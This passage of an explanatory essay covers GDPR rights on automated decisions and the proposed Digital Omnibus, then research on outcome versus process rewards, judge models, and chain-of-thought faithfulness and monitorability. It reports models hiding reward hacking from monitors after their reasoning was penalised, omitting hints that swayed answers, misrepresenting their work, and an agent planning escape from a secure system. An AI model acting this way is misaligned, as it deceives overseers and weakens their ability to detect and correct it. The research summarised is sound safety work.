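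### The Digital Omnibus

These rights may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has already delayed parts of the AI Act.

The Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that it would list when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. People would keep the right to contest the decision. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier for controllers to refuse access requests they considered abusive.

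None of these GDPR changes is law yet. According to the digital rights group EDRi's analysis in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a first compromise among member states in March dropped several of the Commission's proposals and left the definition of personal data unchanged. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to a campaign site's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, and the current Articles 15 and 22 apply until any changes take effect.

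People usually need to make an access request to get an explanation, so the rules on access matter here. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), a November article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

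### Whether a right to contest sets a standard

The rights to an explanation and to contest a decision can together expose a bad inference, but they do not set a standard for how good an inference has to be. Suppose the lender refuses the woman from a town because its model learned that low earners in towns default. The lender tells her, truthfully and in plain language, that it would have approved the loan if she had lived in the countryside. That explanation could well be enough under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

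She contests the refusal and says she has had the same job for eight years. An employee reads her letter, sees that the model has a good record overall, and confirms the refusal. She has received an explanation, given her point of view and had a human reconsider the decision. Article 22 has no rule on whether the employee should have changed the decision. Under *Vavilov*, by contrast, a Canadian court could set aside an official's decision if the reasoning rested on an unfounded generalisation.

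A court could try to read such a standard into the GDPR. A right to contest would mean little if a company could reject every objection without considering it, so the reviewer arguably has to answer the substance of each objection. A court could also rely on the general duty in Article 5 to process data fairly, or on the requirement for appropriate statistical procedures. These arguments have some force, but in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the CJEU decided what the customer had to be told about the assessment. It did not decide how strong the evidence for refusing her a €10 contract had to be. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences would address that question directly.

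Explanations also depend on one person noticing a problem and pursuing it, which took the Austrian customer years. They suit mistakes that show up in a single case, such as a score that contradicts the stated method. The problem Ewert suspected would show up only in a comparison of many prisoners' results, which the prison service was far better placed to make than he was.

A company may also be able to avoid Article 22 by giving a score less weight. *SCHUFA* covers scores that a lender draws on strongly. If a loan officer really treats the score as one factor among several, as Wisconsin requires of its judges, the decision is probably not "based solely on automated processing". The applicant then has a much weaker claim to an explanation, even though the score could still tip the decision against her.

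## Rewarding correct answers and rewarding correct reasoning

Judges can review an official's reasoning as well as the result, and developers face a similar choice when they train a language model. They can reward the model whenever its final answer is correct, which is called outcome supervision, or they can also grade the steps that led to the answer, which is called process supervision. Either way, training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely, so the choice affects what developers can infer about the model's reasoning from a high score.

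### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a model has to solve this problem. A loan applicant earns €1,900 a month, and pays €700 in rent and €300 on an existing loan. How much will she have left over in three months? The answer is €2,700. Here are two attempts:

| Step | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payments | 700 + 300 = 1,100 (wrong) | 700 + 300 = 1,000 |
| Left each month | 1,900 − 1,100 = 900 (wrong) | 1,900 − 1,000 = 900 |
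| Left in three months | 3 × 900 = 2,700 | 3 × 900 = 2,600 (wrong) |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 |
| Process reward | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The first attempt makes two mistakes that cancel each other out. The second is sound until the last line. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, give simple formulas for the two rewards. The outcome reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The process reward is

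R_process = correct steps / total steps.

A developer can also combine them, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

R = λ × R_process + (1 − λ) × R_outcome.

With equal weights, the first attempt earns 0.67 and the second 0.33, so training would still favour the first, despite its cancelling errors. The second attempt earns more only if λ is above 0.75.

Much also depends on how the grader checks a step. A program that compared only the number at the end of each line with a worked solution would pass the second line of the first attempt, because 900 is the right figure. It would have to check the subtraction to catch the mistake.

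### Early experiments with step-level feedback

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured wrong final answers and mistakes in the reasoning separately. They found that outcome feedback reduced wrong answers efficiently because it needed fewer labels, while process feedback, or something that approximated it, helped reduce mistakes in the reasoning. They recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete test of the answer exists, and process feedback elsewhere. They also noted that in some fields, such as education, people care about the steps themselves.

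A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained reward models to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems. People labelled each step of a solution as correct or not, and the reward model learned to predict those labels. It could then pick the most promising of many candidate solutions. The researchers reported that this method solved 78 per cent of a representative set of test problems, a strong result at the time, and released the 800,000 step labels.

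The researchers also compared the two kinds of feedback by training smaller reward models on identical solutions and changing only the feedback, using a large reward model in place of human graders. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. It beat both automatic checking of final answers, which can pass a solution like the first attempt above, and outcome labels from the large reward model, which are less prone to that error. The second comparison is more informative because the researchers thought their dataset probably exaggerated how often bad solutions reach the right answer.

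Mathematics suits process supervision because its steps are usually clear and people can agree on which are wrong. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* acknowledged that nobody knew how far the results would extend to other fields. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides annotated errors for research on this question and lists medicine and law among the fields where it remains open. A lender's assessment of an applicant is closer to work in those fields than to mathematics.

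### Reward models that are right for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also be right by accident. Many developers now use a language model as the reward model, in the role of a judge. It reads a request and two answers, writes out its reasons, and picks one answer as better. The usual test of a judge is how often it picks the answer that people picked, and a judge that guessed would pass half the time.

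Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested whether judges also give the reasons that people give. They started with 1,000 comparisons from an existing dataset in which human experts had explained their preferences. The language model GPT-5 broke each explanation into three to seven specific points and discarded vague ones. The researchers checked 93 of these lists by hand and found that they reflected the original explanations.

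Each judge then had to list a fixed number of reasons, such as five, before giving its verdict. Another language model matched the judge's reasons to the human ones and scored each match from 0 to 1. It could use each reason only once, so a judge could not earn credit for several human points with one broad remark. The researchers call the result rationale consistency:

rationale consistency = average over all comparisons of (total matching score / number of human reasons).

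In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements for "Tips" with a "count limit 100". The human experts preferred answer B and made four points: A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, and B left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also chose B. o3's reasoning included the missing name, the excess length and B's omission, so it scored 3/4. o3-mini's reasoning scored zero because it cited B's emojis, clear labels and "Under 100 Characters" heading, without checking the length of the advertisements.

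Across 19 leading models of the time, the two measures generally rose together, with large exceptions. o3-mini agreed with people's verdicts about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. Google's Gemini 3 Flash similarly matched the larger Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but had much lower rationale consistency. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on that measure.

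The measure seems fairly stable. Scores hardly changed when the researchers used a different language model for the matching. The ranking of judges was also similar on a separate set of creative writing comparisons with different annotators.

Wang and colleagues then used the measure in training. Their rationale reward depends on how many of the human reasons a judge finds and how high it lists them. For each of the judge's reasons that matches a human one, they calculate the share of its reasons up to and including that one that match. They add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge lists five. If its first and third match, the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If its fourth and fifth match instead, the reward is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16.

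They multiplied this by the outcome reward:

R_final = R_rationale × R_outcome.

Multiplying the two rewards is stricter than the weighted sum above. The judge earns nothing for a wrong verdict, however good its reasons, or for a correct verdict with no matching reasons. With the rationale reward alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

Outcome rewards alone made the judge's reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25 per cent in the original model to 21 per cent after outcome-only training, but rose to 37 per cent with the combined reward. Both versions earned almost the same outcome reward during training, so a developer watching only that number would have missed the difference. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent under outcome-only training and fell to almost zero under the combined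 reward. On creative writing, which was not in the training, the combined reward raised consistency only from 24 to 25 per cent, but outcome-only training cut it to 17 per cent.

The judges with better reasons also gave better verdicts. The larger of two trained judges scored 87.1 per cent on the RM-Bench benchmark, compared with 84.9 for the outcome-only version, and 82.0 against 75.7 on JudgeBench, which is harder. The researchers then used the combined-reward and outcome-only judges to train another language model. With the combined-reward judge, the model scored 69 per cent on creative writing, against 62 with the other. Its advantage on difficult general requests was two points, within the margin of error.

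Rationale consistency measures whether a judge's stated reasons agree with human reasons, not whether they caused its verdict. A judge could pick the longer answer for its length and then list the points an expert would make, and the combined reward would reinforce this. The better verdicts are some evidence against this, since changing only the explanations would not have improved them. But they do not show which reasons the judge used in any one case.

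Human reasons are also an imperfect standard. The user who asked for a "count limit 100" may have meant words, or a total across all the advertisements. In the creative writing set, the researchers dropped cases where annotators disagreed, which reduced 350 comparisons to 207. Many of the 143 dropped comparisons may have had no agreed judgment for a model to match.

Wang and colleagues call a judge that is right for the wrong reasons "deceptively aligned", a much looser use of the term than the original. Evan Hubinger and colleagues used it in 2019 for a model that has a different goal from its developers and behaves well during training to avoid being changed. Nothing in the o3-mini results suggests a hidden goal. Looking at emojis and headings instead of counting characters is better described as shortcut learning, like that of the X-ray models that recognised the hospital.

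### Whether a model needs the reasoning it writes

Many developers now train language models with an outcome reward that a program can calculate, for example by comparing the model's answer with a known solution. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, but the program scores only the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test whether the reasoning becomes more useful as the answers improve.

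The first is the Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR. The researchers cut the model's reasoning off after k tokens (words or parts of words) and make the model answer at once. They record p_k, the probability it then gives to the answer it originally reached, and compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens of reasoning. Then

CIR = (1/T) × the sum, for k from 1 to T, of JS(p_k, p_T).

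JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. If a model gives its answer a 90 per cent probability at every point in the reasoning, CIR is zero, and the reasoning made no difference to the answer. If the probability is 10 per cent for the first half of the reasoning and 90 per cent for the second half, CIR is about 0.27 (using base-2 logarithms).

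The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader can get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the rest to another language model, which answers once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they differ. A low score is more informative than a high one, because it means the reasoning was too vague to settle the answer without the question. Reasoning can easily score high while leaving out steps, as long as it still points to an answer.

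The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, the model wrote out slopes and equations that another reader could check. On a task of rotating and cropping grids of numbers, its accuracy could rise even as its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

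To test whether the model needed its reasoning, the researchers trained further copies that had to answer immediately, and kept everything else the same. On tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, the copies that wrote out reasoning were on average about 5 points less accurate than those that answered immediately. On tasks where at least one of the measures ended high, they were 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the low scores were real, because the accuracy comparison does not depend on either measure.

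Two changes improved the model's reasoning. In the first, the researchers showed the model a few worked explanations from a stronger model before training it with outcome rewards. With 64 examples, CIR on eight difficult tasks ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR ended at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. In the second, they added CIR or SR to the outcome reward, which improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy. Because a model could inflate SR by copying the question into its reasoning, the researchers also tried a stricter version that removes any restatement of the question, and the gains remained.

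The experiments used models with at most seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Low CIR is also harmless in some cases, such as when a model can answer 7 × 8 without working it out. It becomes a problem when someone reads the model's explanation as the grounds for a decision. Neither measure establishes that the reasoning is correct, because a model could depend heavily on a clear argument with a mistake in it.

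Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined the internal activity of a still smaller model at 13 points during this kind of training. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from that activity. The model's accuracy on the first try rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, but the classifiers became no better at detecting mistakes. At the first point they measured, the model could already solve 94.5 per cent of a sample of the problems when given 256 tries at each. The result suggests that outcome rewards made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, without helping it represent mistakes more clearly. The evidence comes from one model on school arithmetic, where accuracy improved only slightly.

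### How often a correct answer rests on flawed reasoning

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, estimated how common cancelling errors and similar accidents are. They took 2,000 solutions from a mathematics model that had not yet had this training and asked another AI model, Claude, to look for flaws. It found flawed reasoning in 26 per cent of the solutions with correct answers. They also give a simple formula for the problem. If α is the share of attempts with valid reasoning, and ε is the chance that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer anyway, then the expected outcome reward is roughly

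α + ε × (1 − α).

The second term is the reward for lucky answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 300 of 1,000 problems and gets 15 per cent of the other 700 right by accident. It earns 405 rewards, of which 105, or 26 per cent, are for flawed reasoning. If it reasoned soundly on only 50 of 1,000 harder problems, the same rate of luck would produce about 143 accidental successes, or 74 per cent of its rewards. Outcome rewards would therefore be less informative on harder problems, where the model needs more help.

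The value of ε depends on the kind of answer. Wrong reasoning rarely produces exactly 2,700, but a yes-or-no answer such as "this applicant will default" can easily be right by chance. An outcome reward for such forecasts would therefore be much weaker evidence of correct reasoning than one for arithmetic.

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that accidental successes may also teach a model very little. They studied problems that small models initially solved less than 10 per cent of the time. On many of these, the models sometimes reached the right answer and earned the reward, but still succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time at the end of training. Giving them a larger share of correct attempts to learn from did not fix this.

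The researchers then collected correct answers from one of the models and had GPT-5-mini rate the reasoning from 0 to 5. The reasoning was substantially worse on problems the model failed to learn than on difficult problems it did learn, and the gap widened during training.

One of these problems asks for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are all at least zero. The left side equals twice the larger of x + y and z, so both must be at most 4. The region is therefore a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, and its volume is 32. The model instead described a flat square with corners at negative coordinates, which are not allowed. It miscalculated the square's area as 256 instead of 128, then divided by eight for an invalid reason. Its final answer was still 32, which would have earned the full reward.

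Chen and colleagues conclude that the model was using tricks that do not carry over to other problems. Part of their evidence is the ratings, which come from an AI model, and they studied only small models and mathematics. But the example shows why a correct answer to one problem can be poor evidence that a model will solve the next.

### The case for rewarding answers

Despite these problems, outcome rewards have large practical advantages. A program can easily compare millions of answers with known solutions, while people had to label 800,000 steps for the dataset OpenAI released. In experiments by Ye, Yu and colleagues, outcome rewards alone raised a model's average score on five mathematics tests from 23.4 to 49.9 per cent.

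Outcome training may even have improved the reasoning. Claude found flaws in 8 per cent of that model's correct answers after the training, compared with 26 per cent before. The two figures may come from different sets of problems, so the comparison is rough, but it counts against the idea that outcome rewards generally teach models to reason badly. When problems are varied and guesses are rarely right, sound reasoning is probably the easiest way to keep getting the right answer. Wang and colleagues' judges had a much easier alternative to sound reasoning because they only had to choose between two answers.

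A sound answer checker is also harder to fool. If the right answer is 2,700, it will reject 2,600 however confident the writing is. A step grader is usually another trained model, with its own shortcuts. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a good step grader gave low scores to many correct solutions on harder problems. In the same paper, a small model rewarded only with the step grader's scores got 31 per cent of the answers right on a test of school arithmetic, compared with 71 per cent when it was trained with outcome rewards. Its step scores had risen quickly during training while its share of correct answers barely moved. The model had picked up the appearance of careful work, with numbered steps and long explanations. A larger model did almost equally well with either reward, so the damage is not inevitable.

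Step graders can help with one weakness of outcome rewards. A common training method has the model attempt each problem several times and trains it on the difference between successful and unsuccessful attempts, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, eight attempts will all fail about 92 per cent of the time (0.99⁸). Agrawal and colleagues therefore use the step grader only when every attempt has failed, and rely on the answer checker otherwise.

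### Using a step grader as a filter

Ye, Yu and colleagues combine the two kinds of supervision differently in a method they call PROF. The model makes more attempts at each problem than it needs for training. An answer checker divides them into correct and incorrect, and a step grader scores every step. PROF keeps the correct attempts with the highest average step scores, along with either the lowest-scoring incorrect attempts or a random selection of them. It also keeps the numbers of correct and incorrect attempts as equal as possible. The model then trains on the selected attempts with the ordinary outcome reward.

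In this arrangement, the step grader's scores determine which attempts the model learns from but are not used as the reward. The first attempt at the loan applicant's budget would probably be dropped, as long as another correct attempt had better steps. The method still lets some flawed solutions through. When the researchers discarded the lower-scoring half of a set of correct solutions, they removed 66 per cent of the flawed ones, compared with the roughly 50 per cent that discarding half at random would have removed.

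The improvements were modest. On the larger of two mathematics models, average accuracy rose from 49.9 per cent with outcome rewards alone to 51.7 per cent, and the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 8 to 6 per cent. When the step scores were instead added directly to the outcome reward, accuracy fell to 47.3 per cent and the model's answers became long and repetitive. On Llama, a model from a different family, selecting the incorrect attempts at random raised accuracy from 23.6 to 25.4 per cent, but selecting them by step score lowered it to 22.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that the step grader, which came from the same family as the mathematics models, was less reliable on unfamiliar writing.

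### Machine-checked proof

In some fields, a program can check the reasoning itself. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts programs that check a step against a stated rule with learned step graders, which predict whether a step is right and which a model can learn to game. Formal proof is the strictest form of this checking. In a proof language such as Lean, every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and a small program rejects the proof if any step does not. It would reject a proof containing the line 700 + 300 = 1,100, whatever came after that line.

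This removes most of the conflict between rewarding answers and rewarding reasoning. The reward is still pass or fail, but an attempt can pass only if every step is valid, so errors cannot cancel out. How the model found the proof also matters much less. It might have made a lucky guess or relied on a habit that fails on other problems, and its written commentary might have played no part. The proof would be just as good, because anyone can rerun the checker without trusting the model.

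A checker cannot establish that the statement is the right one to prove, or that its assumptions are true. Someone has to translate the original question into the formal language, and a mistake there can produce a valid proof of the wrong claim. A machine could easily have verified Robodebt's calculation, because a person who earns $26,000 evenly over a year does earn $1,000 each fortnight, but the mistake was in assuming that she had earned it evenly.

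If a benefit depends on fortnightly income, a machine could usefully check whether an agency applied the legal formula correctly to someone's payslips. It could prove much less about a forecast that someone will default on a loan, because the main evidence for that forecast has to come from what happened to earlier borrowers.

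## Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

Anyone can check a formal proof without knowing how a model found it. A lender that asks a language model whether an applicant will default cannot check the answer this way, but it can read the model's chain of thought. That reasoning is valid if the conclusion follows from the steps, and faithful if the steps reflect what produced the answer. It can have either quality without the other.

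Suppose a lender refuses anyone who would have less than €1,000 a month left after fixed payments. An applicant earns €1,900 and pays €700 in rent and €300 on a loan. The model recommends a refusal because she has €900 left. This argument is valid, but if the model would have refused anyone with her postcode, its written reasoning is unfaithful. Raising her income to €2,500 would show this, because the model would still refuse her and would have to give another reason.

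A second applicant has the same payments and earns €2,050. The model adds 700 and 300 to get 1,100, calculates that he has €950 left, and recommends a refusal. The argument is bad because he has €1,050 left. But if the model did reach its answer through that sum, the written reasoning is faithful, and a reader can find the mistake and reverse the refusal.

### Planting a hint

A reader can check the sums, but not what caused the answer. Researchers get around this by supplying a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the hint influenced it and look for the hint in its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, defines the result as

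faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

If 100 of 500 answers change to the hinted option when a hint is added, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 30 of those 100 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 30 per cent. This figure is slightly too low if some of the answers would have changed anyway. If ten of the 100 changed to the hinted option by chance, the hint did not influence them, so they should be excluded and the rate should be 30/90, or 33 per cent.

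Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added misleading patterns to prompts, for example by putting the correct answer to every worked example in the same position. The models' answers followed the pattern, but in their written reasoning the models gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had such training, using six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not evidence that the model has disclosed the hint. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their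 reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

Other researchers have measured much higher rates for the same model. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young found a rate of 75 per cent. He suggests that his hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The choice of judge can change the rate considerably. Across the 10,276 influenced answers from 12 models in Young's study, one classification method gave an overall rate of 70 per cent and another gave 83 per cent. A published disclosure rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will disclose an influence when a lender uses it.

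Comparing hints within Young's study is more useful, because the same judge assessed them all. The models acknowledged a hint 79 per cent of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. The rate was 54 per cent for a Stanford professor's opinion, and 36 per cent for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. A loan officer's note above an application saying "this one looks risky to me" is more like the professor's opinion than the answer-key hint.

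Young also searched the models' reasoning and final answers for words connected with the hints. He found them in about 88 per cent of the reasoning but only 29 per cent of the answers. He interprets this as systematic suppression, which goes beyond the evidence, since final answers are short and the models had not been asked what influenced them. But the gap is a problem for anyone who sees only the answer, and outsiders often see little more. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI vendors offer, OpenAI gives customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the text itself, and some Anthropic models leave the reasoning out by default.

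Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes asking models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a coherent-looking argument each time. A reader who saw only one argument would have had little chance of noticing anything wrong. The researchers suspect an underlying bias towards "yes" or "no". The rate of unfaithful reasoning reached 13 per cent for one production model, but was 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. These low rates do not contradict the hint tests, because those tests introduced a strong influence, while this study looked for one kind of bias.

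### Altering the reasoning

In another kind of test, researchers change a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter language model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, 24 per cent of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find the share of the population with at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed the 24 in its reasoning to 20 and let it continue from there. It calculated 6 per cent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 per cent.

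They also cut the reasoning short after each sentence and made the model answer immediately, which is roughly how the CIR measure of Yu and colleagues works. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of science questions, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time, so the model's answer was usually fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

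Two further tests checked whether the written reasoning helped the model in ways a reader could not see. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots did not help the model, though it might have if the model were using the extra time to calculate something it did not write down. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed the model's accuracy, which should have fallen if the original choice of words carried hidden information.

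Larger models relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the larger model could often answer confidently without reasoning. They propose using a less capable model where a faithful explanation matters more than the highest accuracy, though few lenders or hospitals would welcome less accurate answers.

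When a model still answers correctly after an error is inserted into its reasoning, it is hard to tell why. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of 13 models of very different sizes. Mathematical errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50 to 60 per cent and large models' accuracy by much less. The large models may have corrected the errors, which would be good reasoning, or they may have made little use of the written reasoning, and the final answer would be the same in both cases.

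Even when a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, the reasoning may omit a cause of the answer. A model could decide to refuse an applicant because of her postcode, write a biased account of her budget, and then base its recommendation on that account. Changing the account would change the recommendation, so the reasoning would pass a test of whether the answer depends on it, even though it never mentions the postcode.

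### Tasks that are too hard without written reasoning

Several researchers replied in 2025 that these tests set the wrong standard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, accepts in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that readers cannot take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But it asked whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggested that it might. METR compares the text to a scratchpad. Someone who does a division in her head can give any account of how she did it, but if the division is too long to do in her head, she has to write down her working.

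Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this in 2025 by making the hints harder to use. A simple hint gives the answer, while a complex one might identify the right option by the remainder when 3 × 47 + 18 is divided by 4, which a weak model can work out only by writing down the steps. Their experiments covered only Google's Gemini models, but Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated them on 11 models from six families. Dhoot found that the models often followed simple hints without saying so. They followed complex hints hardly more often than chance, and reasoned about them openly when they did.

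The best argument for reading a model's reasoning is that an AI agent trying to break out of a secure computer system would probably have to plan, and would have to write the plan down if it could not hold it in its internal activity. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well an overseer can detect things like this. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because the text only has to reveal what the overseer is looking for.

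The argument is less reassuring for decisions about people, because a postcode, a foreign name or a manager's opinion can tip a judgement without any calculation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) objects to treating necessity as a simple yes or no. It also separates questions about process, such as whether a model applied a certain theorem, from questions about influence, meaning why it gave its answer. For example, a model may need to write out an applicant's budget to add it up correctly, without needing to write that it rounded every doubtful figure against her because of her postcode.

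A model can also mislead people without any visible plan. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that models misrepresented their work after reasoning that contained nothing suspicious, at most a remark that it was time to summarise. The researchers could not tell how much of this was deception and how much was bad habit. In either case, a reader looking for an intention to deceive in the reasoning would often have found none.

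### Penalising what a model writes

An overseer who finds a model admitting to a shortcut may be tempted to train it to stop. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) warned that monitorability might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Google has since published an example in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026) quotes the report's main figures in a post on the forum LessWrong.

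Google examined a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the run, mentions of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

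If the number of hacks grew in proportion to those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who counted only mentions of hacking would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

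OpenAI also accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. The two companies' findings are compatible, because the damage probably depends on how strong the training pressure is and how long it lasts. OpenAI expects that enough of this pressure would degrade monitorability, and it still aims not to grade reasoning in training.

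Avoiding the penalty may not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other possible causes. One is that the same model writes the reasoning and the graded answer, so training that changes its answers may also change its reasoning.

### Newer models

The scratchpad argument weakens as models learn to do more without a scratchpad. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied two abilities that would make written reasoning less informative. The first, solving problems without writing anything down, improved as models became better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their design. The second is controlling what the reasoning contains, such as by leaving out a subject on request. Reinforcement learning and training on text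 written by other models could each strengthen this second ability.

Neither ability is the same as concealment. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its working, and Wang and colleagues call the two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Earlier work by OpenAI was more encouraging, finding that models struggled to control their reasoning even when told that someone was monitoring it. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra, describes the model as far better than its predecessor at both abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

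Developers may be able to slow or reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that rewards a model for reasoning that helps predict what it will do, and reports improvements in models whose reasoning had become uninformative and in others. Researchers do not yet know how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. *Monitoring Monitorability*, another OpenAI paper, found that monitors did better when they could also read a model's reasoning about follow-up questions. This additional reasoning may help a monitor catch misbehaviour, but as a justification for the original decision it has the same weakness that American courts see in reasons an agency's lawyers supply after the agency has acted.

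### What an overseer can infer from the text

An overseer can always check whether the argument is valid and its premises are true. The written reasoning about the applicant with €2,050 a month contains the wrong sum, and correcting it settles the case under the lender's rule, whatever happened inside the model. Where fixed rules determine the answer, faithfulness hardly matters to the person affected.

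A forecast of default leaves much more room for different arguments, because the same file could support a sensible-looking case for lending or for refusing, depending on which facts the model mentions. A convincing argument for refusal therefore does not show that the model would treat another applicant with the same finances the same way. A lender that passed the model's reasoning on to the applicant also might not meet its duty under EU law to explain the procedure it actually applied.

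An admission in a model's written reasoning deserves more weight than an omission. If the model writes that it is refusing an applicant because of her postcode, the lender has a strong reason to investigate. If it does not mention the postcode, how much the lender can conclude depends on the disclosure rate, which is how often the model mentions an influence when there is one. Suppose the postcode influences 200 of 1,000 refusals, and the model mentions it in a quarter of those cases and in none of the others. The postcode then influenced 150 of the 950 refusals that do not mention it, or 16 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of all refusals. With a disclosure rate of 90 per cent, the figure would fall to about 2 per cent. Few overseers will know the rate for the influence that worries them, and Google's experience suggests that training can change it.

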